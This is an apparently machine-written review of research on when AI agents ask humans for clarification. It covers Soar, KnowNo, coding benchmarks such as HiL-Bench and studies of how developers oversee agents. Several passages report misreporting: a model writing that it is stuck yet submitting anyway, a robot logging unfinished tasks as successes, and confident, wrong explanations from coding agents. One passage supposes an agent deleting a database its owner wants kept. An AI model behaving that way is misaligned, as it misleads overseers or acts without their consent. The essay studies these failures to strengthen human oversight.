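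Ten people who had played Minecraft each served as the expert for 15 tasks. In one version, the agent showed the expert a log of its actions. Every version completed all the easy tasks without help.

| Version | Medium tasks completed | Expert's time per medium task | Hard tasks completed | Expert's time per hard task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expert | 64% | 0 s | 10% | 0 s |
| Expert reads the log | 86% | 81 s | 68% | 310 s |
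| Smaller questioning model | 94% | 57 s | 78% | 122 s |
| Larger questioning model | 96% | 33 s | 82% | 79 s |

All the versions with an expert used the same counter, so the differences between them come from how the agent asked and what it did with the reply. On hard tasks, the larger questioning model cut the expert's time by about three quarters compared with the log.

Wang and colleagues chose the limit of three after trying others on two tasks. For a stone pickaxe, raising the limit from one to three cut the expert's share of total time from nearly 30% to 10%, but above three the agent succeeded much less often. For a wooden sword, it always succeeded with limits up to five. The best limit depends on the task. These two tasks are also examples of the medium and hard levels in the main test, which may have made three look slightly better than it would elsewhere.

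A counter also works only if a program can recognise the failures. In Minecraft, a time limit is enough, because an agent with the wrong tool never gets its stone. But a household robot that puts the beans in the wrong cupboard still finishes on time, so the counter doesn't record a failure.

### Asking when several options remain plausible

An agent can ask for help before it fails if it has a usable measure of its own uncertainty. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) describes KnowNo, a method that lets a robot controlled by a language model ask a person when it is uncertain. Language models can be confident and wrong, so KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets the threshold for uncertainty based on the model's performance on earlier examples.

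In an invented example, a designer wants the robot's shortlist to include the right action at least 90% of the time. The designer collects 19 requests with known right answers, gives the model a few possible actions for each, and records the probability the model assigns to the right one. The second-lowest of these 19 probabilities, say 0.20, becomes the cut-off. For each new request, the robot shortlists every action with a probability of at least 0.20. If the shortlist has one action, the robot takes it. If it has more than one, the robot asks a human.

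| Request | Bring the red mug | Bring the blue mug | Bring the glass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bring me the mug" | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.11 | Two actions remain, so the robot asks which mug |
| "Bring me the red mug" | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.03 | One action remains, so the robot brings the red mug |

The 90% comes from counting places in a ranking. If the new request comes from the same source as the other 19, the probability the model assigns to its right action is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. It falls below the cut-off only in the lowest two places, which happens 10% of the time.

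The method also adjusts for an overconfident model. Such a model would give some right answers very low probabilities, so the cut-off might be 0.05 instead of 0.20. The robot would then keep both mugs even after the clearer request, and would ask an unnecessary question. The guarantee covers how often the right action is kept, but the robot has to ask more questions to meet it when the model is poor.

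Having more than one surviving action is much like a tie impasse in Soar, except that the model ranks the actions, but its track record gives too little reason to trust the ranking.

The 90% is an average over requests, so a robot could do much worse on one rare kind of request and still meet it. The figure also depends on the new requests resembling the old ones, the right action being among the options, and the person answering correctly. If the robot moved to a different household, it would need new examples before anyone could rely on the figure. KnowNo's guarantee also applies to completing tasks that need several steps.

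KnowNo doesn't require retraining the language model, so it is easy to add to an existing robot. Fan and Lan grade mechanisms by how far they control an agent, and they place KnowNo's trigger one level below the top. The trigger reliably makes the robot ask, but the robot's experience, including the answers it receives, doesn't change the cut-off for asking.

Later systems change whom the agent asks and what it asks about. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies the rule to a team of robots. Each robot works out its own set of possible actions, and if that set doesn't contain exactly one action, the robot can ask other robots or a person for help.

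A robot may also be unsure for reasons that a person can't help with. If someone says "bring me the mug", only that person knows which mug they want, but the robot can find out for itself whether the mug is in the dishwasher. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, by Suri, Mathur and colleagues, separates uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's own predictions. It measures uncertainty over the parameters of the agent's tools. A flight-booking tool, for instance, needs a date and a destination, so the agent can tell which of the two the user hasn't settled. This restores some of the benefit of a typed impasse, because an unfilled parameter indicates what to ask about, as an empty goal did for Rosie.

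Researchers need both clear and vague requests to test whether an agent asks at the right time. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) takes existing tests of shopping and household tasks and makes half of the requests vague, by removing words such as "black" or "leather" from a shopping request or reducing a household command to "put a mug somewhere". An agent scores well only if it asks about the vague requests and carries out the clear ones without asking.

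### Coding agents and incomplete requests

Coding agents often face this problem because people leave out a lot when they ask for changes to software. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 500 real problem reports from open-source projects. GPT-4o wrote a shortened version of each report that left out most of the detail, and also played a user who had read the original.

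In one experiment, each agent received either the full or the shortened report and was told that it could ask questions. A neutral prompt said it could ask if anything was unclear, while a strong one said that asking was critical to success.

| Model | Asked needlessly, neutral prompt | Failed to ask, neutral prompt | Asked needlessly, strong prompt | Failed to ask, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
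| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 97% | 6% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer errors of both kinds with the stronger prompt. Llama started asking about almost everything, DeepSeek-V2 asked less, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked. So a sentence in the prompt is an unreliable replacement for an impasse, at least with models of that generation. The shortened reports lacked the error messages and code that real users often include even in vague reports, so the gaps should have been fairly easy to notice. But Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that noticed a gap later got no credit.

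In another experiment, the agents had to ask, and all six solved more of the shortened problems than they had without asking. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its performance with the full reports, and Llama reached 54% of its own.

The better agents looked through the code before they asked. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder obtained nearly the same amount of information, but Claude used about four questions per problem and Qwen about six. Qwen asked where to find the relevant files in only about a fifth of the problems, and it tended to search the code for them again even after the user had told it. Rosie attaches a reply to the piece of knowledge that prompted the question, but nothing in Qwen's procedure ensured that it would use the reply.

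Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, separated the decision to ask from the coding. One part of their system looks for missing information while another writes the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system solved 69.4% of problems with incomplete descriptions, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. It asked few questions about simple problems and more about complex ones. This suggests that the model could already recognise many gaps but overlooked them when it also had to write the code.

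### Gaps that appear only during the work

A Soar agent can reach an impasse at any point in a task, whereas most tests of clarification put the gap in the opening request. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) hides three to five gaps in each of 300 tasks, half about writing software and half about querying databases. A database question might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can ask a simulated human, which answers only questions about one of the hidden gaps.

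An agent discovers many of these gaps only after it starts work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database tasks but not look at the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of these gaps.

The table shows how many tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then when it had to ask.

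| Model | Databases, full information | Databases, had to ask | Software, full information | Software, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

These falls are partly due to the requirement that an agent resolve every gap to solve a task. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps, it asks about all four only 14% of the time (0.61⁴). In three independent attempts, it would succeed at least once about 36% of the time, close to Claude's 39.3%. An agent can therefore ask about most gaps and still fail most tasks. This requirement doesn't explain all of the difference, though, because the two GPT models asked about only 14% and 23% of the gaps in the database tasks. Developers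 have released stronger models since these tests, but better coding alone wouldn't help much, because the tested models could already solve most of the tasks when they had the information.

Trinh and colleagues also found that a model that notices a gap does not always ask about it. In 45% of one category of Claude's failures, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. Soar couldn't do this when it was unable to select an operator, because the impasse that registers the problem also holds up the decision. A language model can write that it is stuck and then continue generating text.

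To score the questions themselves, Trinh and colleagues combine two measures. Recall is the share of gaps the agent asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that concerned a gap. The combined score is their harmonic mean:

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an agent asks 50 questions and finds four of five gaps, but only four of the questions are relevant, its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. Its score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 14.5%, so an agent can't score well just by asking about everything.

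### Training models to ask

Trinh and colleagues then used these measures to train Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model. The model received 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, it received up to one more point, depending on the share of gaps it had found.

With these numbers, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of hitting a gap, since 0.25 × 0.3 equals 0.75 × 0.1. The bonus at the end lowers this threshold. The reward therefore favours asking, which makes sense for a model that starts out asking too little.

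On tasks it hadn't seen, the trained model asked about more of the gaps, wasted fewer questions and solved more problems. Training on database tasks also improved its questions about software, and vice versa, so it seems to have learned something general about when to ask. Each field had only 30 test tasks, and each training run used only 120 tasks.

Asking also takes skill when the learner lacks an idea or a method instead of a fact. In *Socratic Students*, Ambati, Niu and colleagues (2025) studied two small language models (the students) that could ask a larger one (the teacher) questions. The researchers chose mathematics and programming problems that the teacher could solve but the students usually could not. The teacher was allowed to explain anything except the final answer.

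Six turns of conversation alone raised one student's chance of getting a mathematics problem right at least once in five tries by 0.78, and the other's by 0.85. Much of this gain may be due to the teacher's explanations, which could cover nearly the whole solution. To improve the questions, Ambati and colleagues generated several at each turn and checked how well the student did after getting the teacher's reply to each. They then trained the student to prefer the questions that had helped most.

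The trained students reached the untrained students' final performance three turns sooner. Training on questions from a stronger model helped only slightly more than training on the student's own best questions, with average improvements on mathematics of 22.4% and 20.9% for one student. A model can therefore learn to ask better questions without a better questioner, provided it can measure which questions helped. Measuring this was easy here because the problems had known answers and the teacher was a program that could keep answering without tiring. A human teacher would also have to answer every question that was later rejected.

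*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* rewards questions that reduce the agent's uncertainty about what the user wants, and gives no credit for fluency or politeness alone. *Asking What Matters* (2026) also trains models to ask about incomplete software tasks, and aims to reduce the burden on users.

### Where the answer goes

All this training changes how a model asks, but it doesn't store what the teacher said. Trinh and colleagues penalize repeated questions only within one task. If a user with an unusual definition of a quick pit stop uses the phrase again next week, the trained model will still have to ask what it means, though it may be better at asking.

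A Soar agent learns a rule from a single answer by chunking. A language-model agent can store an answer in one of several places, and the designer's choice of place determines how long the answer lasts.

| Where the agent keeps the answer | When it can use it again | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation or prompt | Until that text is gone | Long conversations make the model less reliable |
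| A memory file or database | When it finds and reads the note | The note may be false, out of date or too general |
| A stored skill, such as a piece of code | When it selects the skill | The skill may run in the wrong circumstances |
| The model's weights | In later tasks generally | Training takes many examples, and one wrong fact is hard to remove |

Most agents use the first option. Ambati and colleagues note that models typically hold new information only in the conversation, and call this fragile. Wang and colleagues' Minecraft agent adds the expert's advice to the planner's instructions only temporarily. The system they based it on had a memory that saved successful plans, but they removed it to test what the agent could do without earlier solutions. As a result, an expert who had explained how to mine stone might have to explain it again in the next task.

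A memory database lasts longer. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated household robot one that it could search by meaning. After each task, the robot writes a report on the task, what it did and whether it believes it succeeded. Before a similar task, it can look up the report and reuse the plan. This robot doesn't ask people questions, but an agent that does could save the answers in the same way.

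Shaji and colleagues found that the robot's language model sometimes treated unfinished tasks as complete. With this method, it may then save them as successes. An accurate note can also mislead if it leaves out the conditions under which it applies. If a user tells a coding agent to use British spelling in one document, and the agent records only "use British spelling", it may later change the spelling in a document for American readers. Chunking would take these conditions from the reasoning that produced the result, but an agent that writes notes has to include them itself.

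Stored skills are more like Soar's rules. Fan and Lan cite Voyager, a Minecraft agent that saves behaviours as reusable skills once it has checked that they work. They also describe SkVM, which tracks how its skills perform, rebuilds those that fail repeatedly and restores an earlier version if a change makes things worse. These systems learn mainly from their own attempts. A designer could have them turn a person's answer into a skill, but would still need a way to tell when the answer applies.

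### How often deployed agents ask

The tests above use prepared tasks, most of which start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on actual use, from 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

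One would expect this pattern from an agent that has some idea of when it is uncertain. As Anthropic acknowledges, though, it doesn't show that the agent asked at the right moments or that its questions were necessary. Some of the stops may also have come from product features, such as a mode for planning before acting.

The company used Claude to sort a sample of stops by reason. The five most common reasons are below, with a rough judgement of whether a stored answer could prevent a similar stop later.

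| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops | Could a stored answer help next time? |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Sometimes, if the user's preference carries over |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Rarely, because the results will be new |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Sometimes, if the user often leaves out the same thing |
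| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | Often, if the agent can store them safely |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Only if the user gives lasting permission |

Even an agent with a perfect memory would keep asking some of these questions, because about a fifth of the stops were to find out something that had only just happened, and a request for approval may have nothing to do with missing knowledge.

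Anthropic also reports that its own staff intervened an average of 3.3 times per session in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is a little like the fall in Rosie's interactions, but the figure counts human interventions, not the agent's questions. Staff may have become better at giving instructions or more willing to leave the agent alone, and the agent also improved during those months.

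New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted more often than new users, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. These figures don't show whether the agent had learned anything from its users. Testing this would require counting the questions that the same agent asks the same user over many similar tasks, with its memory switched on and then off.

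## Gaps that raise no question, and the limits of the teacher

Even a careful count of an agent's questions leaves out the mistakes the agent makes without asking. Huffman and Laird conceded that an agent of their design reaches no impasse when it does a task correctly but inefficiently. Rules that are wrong or too broad also go undetected, as do instructions the agent misunderstood.

### Gaps that cause no impasse

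Instructo-Soar checks whether a step leads to the goal, not whether another step would get there sooner. If the teacher tells it to pick up a small metal block with the gripper rather than the magnet, the program can work out why the gripper succeeds but not why it is the better choice. Huffman and Laird left general preferences, such as choosing the method that is quicker or uses fewer resources, to later research.

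In *Interaction for Task Instruction and Learning*, Thomaz, Lieven and colleagues describe this condition as a plateau, where performance is steady but a better method would improve it. The learner may not know that a better method exists, so something has to push it to look for one.

Wrong knowledge causes an impasse if it conflicts with something else the agent knows. If one rule proposes going to the yellow table and another proposes fetching the magnet, Soar can't choose between them and the agent asks. But if nothing conflicts with a wrong rule, it fires and the agent doesn't ask. Huffman and Laird don't check new rules for consistency with old ones. They argue that their method favours consistency anyway, because the agent learns only when its existing knowledge runs out, and then builds on that knowledge. But if the existing knowledge is wrong, the new rules can be consistent with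 the mistake.

Instructo-Soar can't recover from wrong knowledge, whether it came from the designers or the teacher. As a result, nobody can teach it a general rule first and the exceptions later. For example, after telling it never to grasp red blocks, a teacher can't add that the ones with safety signs are fine.

Chunking makes recovery harder because it adds rules without changing the old ones. *Recovery from Incorrect Knowledge in Soar* proposes correcting the agent's decisions rather than its rules. For example, if a bad rule proposes grasping a hot pan, the agent could learn another rule that rejects the proposal. The bad rule would stay in memory but do no harm. The paper demonstrates this for knowledge about choosing between operators and presents extensions for other kinds of knowledge.

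### How a broad rule removes a useful question

When Huffman and Laird removed some of Instructo-Soar's knowledge, it guessed a rule for picking up blocks of any size. With its full knowledge, it had learned that the object must be small. Suppose a teacher now asks for a large metal block, which is too wide for the gripper but could be lifted with the magnet.

| | Rule that requires a small object | Rule that covers any block |
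|---|---|---|
| First decision | No rule proposes a step, so there is an impasse | The rule proposes going to the table |
| What the robot does next | Asks how to pick up the block | Closes its gripper on the block and raises its arm |
| What the teacher says | To use the magnet | Nothing, unless the teacher is watching |
| What the robot learns | A method for large metal blocks | Nothing |
| Questions | 1 | 0 |
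| Does it lift the block? | Yes | No |

The robot may still discover the failure at the end, depending on what it counts as success. If the goal requires the block to be in the air, the robot can see that it isn't and may ask for help then. But Huffman and Laird also give a shorter version of the goal, which requires only that the gripper is raised and holding the object. In another of their examples, the robot uses a rule to infer that a closed gripper directly above an object is holding it. A robot that relied on both this rule and the shorter goal would conclude that it was holding the large block and treat the task as finished.

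### What a falling question rate can mean

Counting questions would make the robot with the worse rule look better. The invented figures below show how the same thing could happen over several months. Each task contains at most one gap, and the agent makes an error whenever it acts on a gap without asking.

| | Both agents, month 1 | Agent A, month 6 | Agent B, month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 | 100 | 100 |
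| Tasks with a gap in the agent's knowledge | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Questions about those gaps | 36 | 9 | 9 |
| Errors made without asking | 4 | 1 | 21 |
| Share of gaps the agent asks about | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Error rate on tasks done without a question | 6% | 1% | 23% |

Both agents now ask a quarter as many questions, but agent A has learned, while agent B has mostly acquired false confidence. The difference shows in their error rates on tasks they do without asking. To measure these rates, someone who knows the right results has to check a random sample of those tasks. If an agent gets only 2% of them wrong, that person has to check about 150 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

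Researchers can also plant gaps and see whether the agent notices them, as Trinh and colleagues did with missing details in software and database tasks. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest setting tasks that an agent can't complete, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file. Repeating such tests over months would show whether the agent still recognises gaps as its questions become rarer.

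In the 2012 tests of Rosie, Mohan and colleagues counted questions and measured accuracy in separate series. The fall in questions is therefore consistent with real learning, but it doesn't show how many commands Rosie carried out wrongly without asking.

### Remedies, and how far researchers tested them

An agent can catch some overly broad rules by showing its guesses to the teacher. In Instructo-Soar's simulated room, a red button turns the light on and off, and a green one makes it dim or bright. When the teacher says to push the red button to turn on the light, the agent guesses that this works whenever the light is off and sits on the same table as the button. It leaves out the colour, so the teacher has to add, "The button must be red." If the teacher just said yes, the agent would go on believing that any button on the table could turn on the light.

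Huffman and Laird showed this check in worked examples, with a teacher who knew what the finished rule should contain. They did not measure how often an ordinary teacher would notice a missing condition, which is probably harder to spot than a wrong one.

The teacher can also start a correction after seeing the agent do something wrong. Instructo-Soar didn't allow this, but its 1995 successor did in a simple form. The successor also corrected itself when an action failed, but a method that works slowly doesn't trigger that kind of correction. Laird and colleagues used a single block-handling task to demonstrate their 1990 technique for correcting an agent's knowledge.

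Mohan and colleagues planned a form of correction for Rosie in which the teacher watches the robot and later suggests a better alternative. Rosie would first have to work out which past event the teacher meant, and it could not do this in 2012.

Huffman and Laird suggested having Instructo-Soar simulate each action before taking it, but they did not build this. Simulation could have stopped the agent from closing its gripper around the explosive block. But it can't supply knowledge that an agent lacks altogether, as Robo-Soar's trouble with triangular blocks showed.

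An agent may also need to ask again when circumstances change. Instructo-Soar asks again if the change affects the conditions of its rules, as Huffman and Laird demonstrated for two procedures.

Some changes don't affect any of a rule's conditions. If a family moves its tinned food from the pantry to a cupboard, the pantry is still there and the old rule still fires. To discover the change, the agent would have to check an answer it had no reason to doubt. Some of the methods with proven guarantees do this by asking at random, but Instructo-Soar and Rosie don't.

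### Instructions that the agent misunderstands

Teachers leave out what they assume the learner already knows, such as what is on the table, what the task is and what they have agreed to call things. Thomaz and colleagues call this shared knowledge common ground and treat it as the basis of instruction. If the teacher and the robot make different assumptions about what they share, they can interpret the same sentence differently even though it makes sense to both.

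They describe experiments by Keysar and colleagues in which two people looked at the same set of objects but knew that each could see some things the other couldn't. Speakers often described a cup by its size among the cups they could see, and listeners often interpreted the description by the cups that they could see. If a robot hears "the middle cup" and sees only two, it may ask which one. But if it hears "the big cup" and the speaker can't see the biggest cup in the robot's view, the robot has a clear match and picks up the wrong cup without asking.

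The 2012 version of Rosie could misunderstand "left of" in a similar way. It learned the phrase from one teacher's point of view and couldn't adopt another. If a second teacher sat on the opposite side of the table and told Rosie to put a block to the left of the pantry, it would put the block on that teacher's right.

The agent also made some choices that a teacher might have wanted to make. If its examples of "left of" included blocks that were level with the reference object, nearer than it or farther away, the agent picked one of these alignments at random.

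A robot can reveal a misunderstanding by telling the teacher what it understood. Thomaz and colleagues report that a robot does more harm by replying "got it" than by saying "I don't get it", because the teacher may wrongly believe that the two of them agree. Describing the object the robot has in mind helps considerably. The robot can also ask, "You are talking about this cup, correct?" Such questions make mistakes easier to correct and can improve success, but they lengthen conversations. If the robot instead shows its understanding by starting the next step, the exchange is quicker, but the teacher may notice a mistake too late.

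People are good at keeping such repairs short. A listener who hears "at the intersection" might reply "the intersection of Bryant and East Street?", which is easier to answer than "Where?" Thomaz and colleagues say listeners prompt a repair about every 80 seconds in ordinary conversation. They also think people are probably better than robots at noticing missing common ground, so the robot should make its interpretation easy to see, for instance on a screen. The teacher then has to pay attention even when the robot has no question.

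### What teachers do besides answer

Ramaraj, Ortiz and Mohan (2021), in *Unpacking Human Teachers' Intentions for Natural Interactive Task Learning*, studied how people choose to teach a robot. Ten participants taught a simulated robot to build walls from coloured blocks, knowing that a researcher was playing the robot according to a set of rules. The researchers sorted the instructions by what the teacher was trying to do. The last column below is a judgement of whether an impasse would prompt each kind of instruction.

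| Teacher's intention | Example from the study | Would an impasse prompt it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Says that all these objects are cylinders | Yes, if the robot needs the word |
| Expand what the robot knows | Scatters the blocks and says that this is not a blue wall | No |
| Evaluate | Builds a wall and asks the robot whether it is one | No |
| Correct | Demonstrates "left of" when the robot doesn't know it | Yes, if the robot recognises the gap |
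| Revise an instruction | Replaces a confusing definition of a vertical line with a demonstration | Yes, if the robot can't interpret the first version |

Expanding and evaluating are the most useful for finding undetected gaps. An example of something that isn't a wall can narrow an overly broad definition, and a test can expose a mistake the robot hasn't noticed. An agent that listens only when it has asked a question would miss both. Rosie let teachers test it at any time, but a robot also has to explain its failures. When one participant's robot said it couldn't build a wall, the participant asked why, and the robot could only repeat that it couldn't.

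One teacher needed 46 turns of conversation and another needed 223 for the same task. Some tested the robot often, while others concentrated on giving more examples. The study was small and the robot only appeared to learn, so the results show how people try to check a learner but not how many real gaps they would find.

### When the teacher is wrong or busy

Participants also made mistakes. One told the robot to do something and immediately said, "Cancel that", which leaves a robot to work out how much of the conversation to forget. Rosie's designers had set this problem aside by assuming an almost perfect teacher. Mohan and colleagues acknowledged that this assumption would not hold for novices, or for complex tasks in which the teacher can't see everything.

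Learning quickly makes such errors more serious. Mohan and colleagues contrast their method with systems that learn from large collections of descriptions written by many people and tolerate mistakes better. If Rosie learns from one example, no others can outweigh a mistake in it. A teacher who answers 100 questions and independently gets each one right 99% of the time has a 63% chance of giving at least one wrong answer.

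Teachers may also be busy. Thomaz and colleagues give the example of an in-car assistant that has to learn when the driver is too busy for it to speak. An agent can save up its questions, but while it waits it has to stop, do something else or continue with a guess. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then present all the changes for review together. This suits a draft document, which is easy to revise, better than a physical task that is hard to undo, such as pouring concrete.

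A question is useful only if the teacher thinks about it. In Kirk and colleagues' grocery test, the teacher approved 15 of 16 proposals. A teacher who said yes every time without reading would have been right 15 times and approved one wrong goal. Because the agent learns a rule from every approved goal, it would have repeated that mistake without asking again.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found similar shortcuts when they interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025 about supervising coding agents. The developers rarely watched an agent at work. When they reviewed the result, many took the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, or treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Some skimmed the changes, and some trusted the agent most in areas they knew least about, such as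 an unfamiliar programming language.

These shortcuts spare developers the slow work of reviewing everything. Each time an agent fixed a problem, developers felt they had to reread all its code in case it had changed something else. But the shortcuts are weakest where the agent has an undetected gap in its knowledge. One developer said an agent's explanation was wrong about 10% of the time, and added, "It is very confident, so you don't get to know."

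Another developer had learned not to leave an agent entirely alone, because it would make an important technical decision in one part of a project and, hours later, a different one elsewhere. A Soar agent with no preference between the two designs would have reached a tie impasse and could have asked. The developers tried to prevent such problems by agreeing on a detailed plan with the agent beforehand, but they often didn't know how much detail it needed.

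Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers. Most gave their agents small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch them. The interviews covered the developers' habits but did not measure how many errors got through.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with use, because people who supervise agents gradually lose the abilities they need to do it. People who approve one request after another stop reading them, and those who no longer do the work lose the skill to judge it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this difficulty in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator still has to take over in the hardest cases. A teacher is in this position once the agent has learned all the routine work, because its remaining questions are likely to concern unusual cases.

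Careless approvals can also affect later behaviour. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent trained on people's approvals may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. A Soar agent that turns each yes into a rule could preserve a careless approval after just one answer.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise. That difference is real, but the evidence for lasting harm is still early. It includes people's own accounts of losing concentration and a study of brain activity during essay writing, neither of which shows what happens to someone who teaches an agent for years.

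Some of their remedies test the reviewer. An organisation can plant errors in an agent's output to see whether people catch them, or watch for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data. They drew their remedies from research in several fields but did not test them together on people supervising agents.

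### Whether questions give people control

One view is that asking at an impasse is a good form of oversight because it brings in human judgement where the agent lacks knowledge. People have limited attention, and an agent that asks for approval at every step uses most of it on steps that are fine.

An open question also makes the teacher think, because no one can answer "What is the goal of the task?" with an automatic yes. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people record their own view before they see an agent's recommendation, since they are otherwise inclined to agree with it. Rosie's open questions have the same effect without an extra procedure. Kirk and colleagues' agent asked yes/no questions, which shortened the teacher's answers but removed this protection against automatic agreement.

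The opposing view is that the agent controls when the person can give input. A teacher who only answers questions sees only the cases in which the agent recognised its own ignorance, and these are a poor guide to other cases. The teacher also has less influence as the agent learns. When Rosie guarded the simulated barracks for 28 minutes without getting stuck, a person who could only answer its questions could not have changed what it did.

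Some decisions also need a person's consent, even when the agent knows enough to act. An agent that knows how to delete a database has no reason to reach an impasse, even if its owner wants to keep the data.

The objections are convincing if questions are the only form of oversight. Asking at an impasse is a good way for an agent to get missing facts and preferences, but people also need ways to intervene that don't depend on the agent having doubts. A designer can require approval for any irreversible action, however confident the agent is. The teacher should be able to interrupt, and someone should check a random sample of the work the agent did without asking.

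The teacher could spend the time that learning saves on those checks. In the invented example, each agent's questions fell from 36 to 9 per 100 tasks. If each answer takes two minutes and each check takes four, the 54 minutes saved are enough to check 13 of the 91 tasks done without a question. The teacher would then have a more than 97% chance of finding at least one of agent B's 21 errors, and a 14% chance of finding agent A's only error.
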